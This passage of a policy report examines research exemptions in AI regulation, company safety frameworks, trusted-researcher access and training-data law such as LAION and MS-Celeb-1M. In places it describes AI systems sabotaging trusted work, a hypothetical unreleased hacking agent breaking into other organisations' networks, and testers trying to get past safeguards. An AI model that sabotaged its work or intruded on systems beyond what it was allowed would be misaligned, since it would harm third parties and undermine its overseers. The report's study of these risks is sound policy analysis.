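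Public access is usually easy to observe, but some cases are unclear. The measures count a company as a provider if it offers generative AI through a programming interface, but they don't define "the public", so a tool sold only to a few hospitals may or may not count as public. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights may not be a provider either, because it generates no content for anyone. The company that builds a public chatbot from those weights is more clearly the provider.

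The test gives more protection to people who use a service than to people the service is used on. If a Chinese employer used its own generative model to rank job applicants, the measures would not apply, because the applicants would never have access to the model. China's Personal Information Protection Law would still require the automated decisions to be transparent and fair.

The measures also exempt any model that stays private, however capable it is. This makes sense for rules mainly about what the public reads and sees, but much less for an AI agent that can reach other organisations' computers from inside the company that built it.

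Later Chinese rules fill part of this gap. Ethics review rules that took effect in December 2023 apply to research itself, including sensitive AI projects. Outside experts must also review certain work, such as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for stronger ethics rules, risk assessment and safety supervision, but it sets no specific test for when an unreleased model needs oversight.

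### A limit based on possible harm

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The exclusion does not apply if developers carry out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

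This test depends on what an experiment could do to people, so a project isn't excluded just because a university runs it or because it uses little computing power. Suppose political scientists build a cheap chatbot that persuades people to change their votes. Testing it on paid volunteers who know about the experiment would probably remain excluded, but releasing it into an online forum during an election without telling anyone would not. In both cases, the model would fall far below the American thresholds.

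The word "potential" means a government can apply the convention before any harm occurs. A company that gave an unreleased hacking agent access to the internet could lose the exclusion before the agent broke into anything, because a break-in could expose people's private data. But almost any test on people has some potential to affect their rights, and the convention sets no threshold for how likely or serious the interference must be. Article 3 creates no body to decide this in advance, so a cautious researcher might abandon a harmless study, and a company that is confident it qualifies for the exclusion might go ahead with a dangerous one.

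The virus-design model is a difficult case for this test too. Experiments on an isolated computer may not interfere with anyone's rights, but a thief who copied the weights could do enormous harm. Whether the exclusion still applied would depend on whether "potential" includes the danger of theft, and the article is unclear on this.

The convention also binds governments, not developers. A state that joins must apply it to public authorities and companies acting for them, but has more freedom over how to treat other private developers. A company may therefore have no new duties until its government passes a law. Under Article 25, governments should exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts", even when the convention excludes the research itself.

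## Research labels and exceptions in AI companies' own policies

AI companies' own policies can cover some of what these laws leave out, because a company can promise to test models of any size before release. But companies also make exceptions for products they label experimental, models they use only in-house, and outside researchers they trust. The company that benefits from such an exception usually also writes it and decides when it applies.

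### Research previews and experimental releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. More than a million people signed up within five days, most of them for reasons other than helping with research. OpenAI described ChatGPT's training method and listed some known limitations, such as confident wrong answers, but did not publish a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and remaining risks. It announced a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February 2023 and published its first system card for a model behind ChatGPT with GPT-4 that March.

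The label didn't help OpenAI avoid a legal duty, because no law required a system card in 2022. It was partly accurate, since the company did learn from how people used the product. But it described only the developer's purpose, and a student who relied on a wrong answer was in the same position as the user of any finished product.

By 2025, labelling a model "experimental" could delay safety reports that AI companies had promised to publish. In July 2023, Google and six other developers told the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model for developers and paying subscribers on 25 March 2025. Within days it opened the model to free users too, without having published a model card, its name for a short safety document.

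Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the card because it considered the release experimental, a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch. Doshi said Google planned to publish the card when the model became generally available and had already done safety testing, including adversarial testing.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release and about two months before general availability. Critics found it sparse, and several pointed out that it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

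Google's explanation would have been reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but it was much less convincing once anyone with a free account could use the model. If the safety tests were complete, as Doshi said, the label delayed only the publication of the results, and outsiders had to take them on trust in the model's first weeks.

Google's practice later improved. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" in November 2025 with a model card, and published a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. But companies can also use labels other than "experimental" to justify releasing a model without such documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, with a spokesperson saying it was not a frontier model.

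The law now leaves less room for this, at least for the largest models. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, whatever the developer calls the release. A company could still argue that a public preview falls under the exception for evaluation, and OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing ChatGPT would have suited that argument quite well. But the argument should fail when millions of people use the model for their own work.

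### Which in-house models the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and managing severe risks from its models. Early frameworks focused on what a company should do before release. The three largest American developers have since extended theirs to cover some internal use, though the wording differs between them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly deployed model, with no exception for previews. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines the model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment here means an AI system with access to sensitive assets might sabotage the work people trust it to do.

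At a minimum, this includes "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". Research use can therefore bring a model under this policy, whereas it may exempt a model from the EU AI Act. But the policy doesn't list weapons among the grounds for covering an internal model. If a new model were unusually good at designing pathogens but no better at research or sabotage, Anthropic would not have to include it until release.

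Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when the model is first used, the model could do weeks of research before anyone outside learned of it. Anthropic does have some checks before that point. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review process before internal deployment and explains in detail how the company monitors internal use.

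The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

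In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI decided that month to rewrite the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", long before release or internal use. OpenAI called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

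Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally required a safety case review before the external launch of a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that reach the critical capability levels for machine-learning research.

| Company | Words that bring in internal use | What follows | What can stay outside |
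|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "large-scale, fully autonomous research", as a minimum | A published risk analysis | Internal models that add only weapons risk |
| OpenAI | "significant agents deployed only internally" | Capability tests, and safeguards at the High and Critical levels | Internal agents that don't substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind | "large-scale internal deployments" | A safety case review | Smaller deployments, and models below the research levels |

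All three definitions depend on words such as "large-scale" and "significant", and each company applies them to its own models. Although scale is a sensible measure of how much research an agent can speed up, it poorly reflects the danger that an agent will get into other organisations' computers, since one agent with internet access may be enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, deals with this more directly by assigning safeguards to three stages. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and adds protections against misuse when outsiders get access. This is better than a single cutoff at release. But someone still has to decide when a research model becomes an internally deployed one, as under the AI Act.

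Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. A model past that threshold is "highly capable" under the policy, and Anthropic must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted report on such a model.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR attributed much of the increase to AI. The policy's threshold covers aggregate capabilities and uses progress without significant help from AI as its baseline, so METR's estimate is not directly comparable, though it appears close. AI may already have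 been helping a year earlier, which would make METR's baseline too high and understate the speedup. Well-specified tasks may also improve faster than other tasks, which would overstate it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more specific limit on research use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company is adopting the wait as an experiment, and Amodei presents it as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement.

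The wait reverses the usual research exemption, because it restricts capabilities research with the new model but not other uses of it. During the two weeks, Anthropic's staff can test the new model or use it for safety work. They can also continue capabilities research with the previous model.

Suppose the new model would make research 25 percent faster than the old one. The work the company does in 14 days with the old model would have taken 11.2 days with the new one. The 14-day wait therefore sets its research back by only 2.8 days. The setback is larger if each new model is a bigger improvement, and it recurs with each generation.

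The promise depends on what the research is "aimed at", so a project to make training more reliable could count as either safety or capabilities work. It also applies only after training ends. Anthropic has previously let staff use versions of a model during late-stage training, and the wording doesn't clearly prohibit researchers from using such a version for capabilities work.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models will pass before humans lose control, and calculates a total delay of 84 days. The calculation is generous to Anthropic in assuming no progress at all during each wait.

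Forecasters have made more detailed estimates. Lifland (2026) reports those of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might accelerate, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They assume that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

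| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days for Lifland | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the apparent consistency between the two sets of figures isn't independent confirmation of either. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high. The figures are most useful for comparing measures. Both sets suggest that a 14-day wait would make a small difference if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, and a much smaller one if it dropped the experiment after one or two models.

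### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision and promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough, as Lotz (2026) also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

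The delay affects one large training run, so researchers can still do smaller research, test new training methods, and prepare the run that will start in January. This is probably why the AI Futures Project's model estimates such a small effect. Lifland reports that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

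Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since losing six weeks can take away a good part of a company's commercial lead but hardly change when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability. Better security during those weeks could also reduce the chance of theft, a benefit that an estimate of lost time doesn't measure.

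Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and been about to start later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. There is some evidence that Anthropic gave something up. *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026), a digest of news coverage, relays a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could check the training schedule and, if they are free to, publish what they find.

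Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards catch up. The pause protects the public from misuse but also postpones any legal duties that begin at release.

### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants legislators to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Companies would also have to assess risks each time they began training such a model or deploying it internally, and the government could block either step. Such a law would leave almost no research exemption for frontier development.

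Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own. Häggström argues that a company that believes its work could destroy the world should delay it unconditionally. Anthropic's policy contains the opposing argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That is a good reason for a law that covers everyone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14 days.

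If a statute used the word "significantly", a company might release five updates that each improve a model by 5 percent, or about 28 percent in total, and claim that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. With a cap, a regulator would not have to decide which models count as new, but would still have to distinguish research from other computing.

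### Models with fewer safeguards for approved researchers

Some researchers need answers that a public model refuses to give. A vaccine laboratory may want to know which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and a security firm may need working attack code to test a client's network. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses, can block these answers because they would also help an attacker.

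Anthropic's policy provides for "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". For example, its two November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is generally available, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

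OpenAI announced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can ask to join an invitation-only programme. Malware creation and unauthorised testing remain forbidden.

An identity check makes it easier to hold a user responsible afterwards, but it reveals little about what the user intends to do. Approving an organisation reveals even less about each employee, and an attacker could steal an approved account. The company therefore needs to keep monitoring use after it grants access, and to limit each exemption to the work that justified it. A security firm, for example, has no obvious need for unrestricted answers about pathogens.

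With this kind of access, the company can enforce its terms more easily than with a research-only licence for downloaded weights, because it keeps the model on its own computers and can cut off a user who breaks them. The disadvantage is that the company also chooses who can do the research. A university with a compliance office can complete an application more easily than an independent researcher, and the company may be reluctant to approve its harshest critics.

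Anthropic sets stricter conditions for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers can publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information. Safety testers who receive a less restricted model would benefit from the same freedom to publish.

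### Legal protection for independent testers

Approved access also can't replace independent tests of the public product. A researcher with access to Mythos can study what the underlying model can do, but must test Fable to find out whether its safeguards work. That means trying to get past them, which a company's terms of service may forbid even when the tester intends to report any flaws.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. An independent body such as a university could approve testers in advance, or companies could offer a fair appeal against suspension. Longpre and colleagues argued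 that company-run access programmes were not enough, because a company could favour researchers who agreed with it.

American law already gives testers some protection. In 2020 a federal court held that academics would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law if they broke job websites' terms of service by creating fake profiles to look for discrimination. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it was written for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

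Testers also sought an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, concluding that the obstacles testers described came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms rather than the rule. An exemption would not have restored a suspended account.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Companies can reduce this risk by setting conditions, such as requiring testers to register beforehand, use only their own accounts, avoid other people's data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. Someone who extracted weapon instructions and posted them online would fail those conditions even if they claimed to be a researcher.

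A company's promise also covers only its own legal claims. If a tester's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the developer can't waive the hospital's rights or prevent a prosecution. Legislators could protect testers more widely, but they would have good reason to keep that limit, since the hospital never agreed to take part in the test.

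## Datasets collected for research and used in products

People whose photographs or writing end up in a training dataset have rarely agreed to take part in research. European law still gives researchers exemptions to copy copyrighted works and reuse personal data, partly on the assumption that those affected will lose little. That assumption is weaker when a company builds a product from the results. Companies have built products using LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images.

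### Copying works for text and data mining

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns or other information. A computer usually has to copy the material first, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to allow two exceptions.

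Article 3 lets research organisations (such as universities) and cultural heritage institutions (such as public libraries and museums) copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company building a product, copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. Margoni and Kretschmer note that lawmakers added Article 4 quite late, after a proposal from the Dutch delegation.

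| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | No | Yes, by machine-readable means if the work is publicly available online |
| Can a contract override it? | No | The directive doesn't prevent this |
| How long copies may last | As long as research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

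Rightsholders receive no compensation under either exception. Lawmakers explained in recital 17 that any harm would be minimal because the exception was limited to bodies doing scientific research. That reasoning fits Article 3 much better than Article 4, and it is less convincing even for Article 3 if companies can use what the researchers produce.

To count as a research organisation, a body must have research, or education that includes research, as its primary goal. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A body doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results, but its researchers may partner with companies and use their technology. The university could therefore still rely on Article 3 to copy texts for the résumé-ranking model it built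 with a company, even though the two might struggle to show a "sole purpose" under the AI Act.

Both exceptions require lawful access, which covers anything freely available online. A university that doesn't subscribe to a journal can't use Article 3 to get past its paywall. Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* that this requirement may restrict genuine research or even make the exception unusable.

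### LAION v Kneschke

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI training. The dataset in the leading German case on the two exceptions contains over 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke vs LAION e.V*. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, found some of his pictures in it and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it had no images, only links to them, according to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*.

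Kneschke sued LAION over one photograph, which LAION had downloaded from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited scraping. LAION had downloaded pictures to check whether they matched their captions, and it did not deny making a copy.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It relied on Germany's version of Article 3 and did not decide whether Article 4 also applied. But it suggested that the agency's plain-language notice might have been a valid "machine-readable" opt-out, as Law360 reported. A ruling to that effect would have helped photographers considerably, since many websites put their objections in ordinary terms of use.

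Kneschke lost again on appeal on 10 December 2025. *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), a press release from the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, explains that LAION could rely on both exceptions. Under Article 4, the agency's opt-out counted as Kneschke's own, but it was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. The court also accepted that building the dataset was applied research, because the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at later discoveries. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but this did not disqualify LAION because no company had a decisive influence over it.

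The court defines research broadly. Almost any well-documented dataset might help someone discover something later, so excluding commercial projects depends mostly on the condition about company influence. That condition concerns who controls the research body, but a company can benefit from a dataset without controlling the people who made it.

The ruling also concerned only LAION's own copy. Because the dataset consists of links, a company that wants to train on it has to download the images again and needs its own legal basis for those copies. A company would normally rely on Article 4, so a photographer who had since added a valid opt-out could object to the company's download even though LAION's was lawful. The court allowed a further appeal, which was pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice in July 2026.

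### From mining to model training

The Hamburg courts considered the creation of a dataset, as the law firm Grünecker explains in its summary *AI and Copyright* (2025). Lawyers disagree about whether the exceptions also cover training a generative model on a dataset.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU copyright directive covers copies that a developer makes while compiling training data, but not copies made during training. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports the court's reasoning that memorised lyrics serve no mining purpose and amount to a reproduction inside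 the trained model. The judgment is under appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently on Stable Diffusion, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy under British law, because they did not store the photographs. Both rulings could be right, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model.

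When a university trains a model and a company sells it, the company needs permission or an exception for any copies the model contains of the works it was trained on. If the model contains no copies, the university's exception may have covered all the copying needed, and the company can sell the model without copying any works itself. Article 3 does not make clear whether the university's copying would still be lawful if the university had planned the sale from the start.

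The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle whether Article 4 covers training, one of the questions in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot (European Commission, *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche*, 2026). In his formal advice to the Court, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar accepts that training involves copying. But he recommends that the judges leave the training questions aside because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court doesn't have to follow this advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as still under deliberation in late November.

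### Research on personal data

A copyright exception does not permit researchers to process personal data. Recital 85 of the directive requires any mining of such data to comply with the GDPR, so copying a photograph of a recognisable person can be lawful under copyright and still breach data protection law.

The GDPR normally limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Applicants in the hiring case, for instance, gave their CVs to an employer to get a job. If a university later uses them in scientific research, Article 5 treats this as compatible with the original purpose, provided the university has suitable safeguards. Under Article 89, these include using no more data than necessary and, where possible, replacing names with codes.

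Other provisions relax particular duties. Researchers may store personal data for longer than usual. If they obtained the data from someone else, they needn't inform each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They can refuse a request to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. They can also use sensitive data, such as health records, where EU or national law provides for it.

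Researchers are still subject to the GDPR and need a legal basis for their work, such as consent or a public-interest task. The software company in the hiring case could not rely on the research provisions just because a university had used the CVs first. It would have to show that its own use was lawful, or that its own work was also scientific research. The second argument is more plausible under the GDPR than under the AI Act, because Recital 159 interprets scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work.

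In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Research would have to aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, meet the ethical standards of its field, and either contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. It could also serve a commercial interest. The proposal is separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026, and the definition needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council to take effect.

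Such a definition would let universities with industrial partners record a commercial aim without losing their research status. It would also help a company that develops a hiring tool and publishes a paper about it. The company would still have to show that it aimed to add to general knowledge, but a plausible publication plan might be enough. The AI Act's sole-purpose exclusion would stay as it is, so the same project could count as research when the company collects its data and as ordinary product development when it uses the system.

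Data protection law sometimes still applies when research data is used in a product. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It added that if the developer processed the data unlawfully, this can affect whether another company may lawfully deploy the model, and that the company should make appropriate checks first. This gives a company some reason to ask a university where its training data came from, although staff there may no longer know.

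### American fair use

American copyright law has no fixed exemption for research. Its fair use statute lists scholarship and research among the purposes that may be fair, but courts decide each case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. A non-profit purpose helps under the first factor but isn't decisive.

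In 1994, a federal appeals court held that the oil company Texaco infringed copyright when its scientists photocopied journal articles for their files, even though they were doing research. The publishers offered licences for such copying, and the copying ultimately benefited Texaco's business.

A commercial purpose doesn't rule out fair use. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use because the training was highly transformative. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of the many books it had bought. But he rejected its defence for keeping a central library of pirated books, whether or not it later trained on them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, counted two lower-court rulings that summer in favour of fair use for AI training,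 neither of which binds other courts.

A company that can train lawfully on its own has less need for a university to collect its data. Companies would have more reason to use a research body if courts looked mainly at who made the first copy, but the judge in *Bartz* considered how Anthropic had obtained the books and what it did with them. If other courts take the same approach, an American company that trained on a non-profit's dataset would still have to defend its own copies.

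### LAION-5B and the charge of data laundering

Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* (2023) describes how Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, helped found LAION and worked with a small team of volunteers. They started with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and extracted links to images and the descriptions that website owners had attached to them. Their software downloaded the images, used OpenAI's CLIP model to measure how well each matched its text, and discarded about 90 percent of some 50 billion image-text pairs. LAION published the remaining links and texts in March 2022 as LAION-5B.

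The work cost roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, an article on the news site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had offered to pay for computing. Stability AI later hired two of LAION's researchers.

Stability AI also helped a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich train Stable Diffusion on part of LAION-5B. *Data Laundering*, a newsletter article, quotes the project's acknowledgement of a "generous compute donation from Stability AI" and support from LAION. The group released the model in August 2022, and Stability AI sold access to it through its service, DreamStudio. Two months later, the company raised $101 million from investors.

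Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, called this practice "data laundering" in September 2022. He argued that technology companies were using datasets and models that universities and non-profits had created for research, sometimes after funding that research themselves. A court might excuse the collection because a non-profit had done it. The company could then sell the product, while the researchers would face the questions about copyright and privacy. Baio also cited Meta, which had trained a video generator partly on clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the stock-footage company Shutterstock.

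LAION's public defence is that it publishes links to other people's pictures, not the pictures themselves, and that open data prevents large companies from being the only ones able to train such models. The second point has some merit. Although Google trained its Imagen generator partly on LAION data, academics used the data too, and outsiders could search it for private or illegal material, which they can't do with a company's private dataset.

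When LAION released LAION-5B, it recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it in finished industrial products. But it published the index under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Stability AI could therefore build a business on the dataset without breaking LAION's terms, though the licence could not give it any rights in the pictures themselves.

Baio described the flow of money and data accurately, but the word "laundering" implies that the data came out legally clean. In the EU, that is doubtful for a dataset of links, because a company that trains on it makes new copies that Article 3 does not cover. The word fits a trained model better, since the company may benefit from the copying without having done any. It is also hard to show that anyone chose this arrangement to avoid the law. Stability AI may have donated computing simply because it wanted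 a good open model to exist.

The "decisive influence" test does little to prevent this kind of arrangement. Stability AI did not own LAION, and anyone else could download the dataset on the same terms. A test of preferential access stops a company from passing off its private research department as a non-profit, but not from paying for public research that it is unusually well placed to exploit.

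### How MS-Celeb-1M reached surveillance companies

Commercial use caused more obvious concern when the data were faces. Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help others develop face recognition. It contained about 10 million images of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. The researchers called them celebrities, but many were fairly ordinary people. Others had a public role without being famous, such as Shoshana Zuboff, an academic critic of surveillance by technology companies, and Julie Brill, a former US consumer-protection commissioner.

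Microsoft's licence limited the dataset to non-commercial research. Companies also used it, at least in published research, which the licence arguably allowed. In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* traced papers that used it to IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia and Hitachi, among others. They also found it in papers from SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that supplied surveillance technology in Xinjiang, where the authorities were detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale.

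These papers do not prove that either company put a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M into a surveillance camera. A corporate laboratory can publish an experiment on one dataset and build its product on another. But its engineers would learn from the experiment which methods work best, and they would still know this when they returned to the product, whatever the terms of the dataset's licence.

Microsoft took the dataset down in April 2019. When the *Financial Times* asked why, the company said "the research challenge is over". It did not mention privacy or ask anyone to stop using the data.

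### A study of nearly 1,000 papers

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, examined what happened to MS-Celeb-1M and two similar datasets, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). DukeMTMC consisted of video of people walking around Duke University's campus, and its creators withdrew it in the same month that Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. LFW contained faces from news photographs and remained available. The study's counts are as of 2021.

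The team first looked for derivatives, which included edited or relabelled versions of the data and models trained on it. They used an academic search engine to find papers that cited the originals or the derivatives, and sampled a fifth of the papers for each dataset, up to 400. The first author read the resulting 946 different papers and recorded which dataset, if any, each one had used.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
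|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that cited the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data or a derivative | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020, after withdrawal | 54 | 73 | Not withdrawn |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets covered a fifth of the papers, so the last row suggests about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Some of the researchers behind these uses had probably started before the withdrawal. The true figures could be higher, because the team couldn't find every derivative.

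Most uses were indirect. Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, 11 involved the original dataset, 17 involved derived datasets, and 26 involved trained models. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses were through derivatives. A researcher could therefore depend on a withdrawn dataset without visiting the page that had hosted it.

Peng and colleagues judged that 21 of the 41 derivatives made a new and ethically sensitive application possible. One, for example, added masks to the LFW faces so that developers could train systems to recognise people who cover their faces. Others added labels for gender or race.

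Models trained on a restricted dataset were often released without its restrictions. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three repeated the dataset's ban on commercial use. Nine had licences that expressly allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. A missing licence does not grant permission, but it also leaves developers with no sign that the training data came with conditions.

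Developers were unsure whether those conditions applied to models trained on the data. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, said its lawyers thought a model's weights might be far enough removed from the data to allow commercial use, but that there was no official answer. Peng and colleagues point out that a company would fairly clearly break the licence by training its own model on research-only images, yet downloading a model already trained on them has much the same effect and appeared to be common. They based this on 14 online discussions and called the evidence anecdotal. A survey of companies' products would be more persuasive.

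A dataset can also become commercially useful without changing. The best accuracy on a standard LFW test rose from 84.5 percent in 2010, which was too low for most products, to 99.9 percent by 2021. Only three of the 38 results listed on the LFW website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. LFW's creators could hardly have written terms for this market in 2007, because it did not exist yet.

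### Later audits of dataset licences

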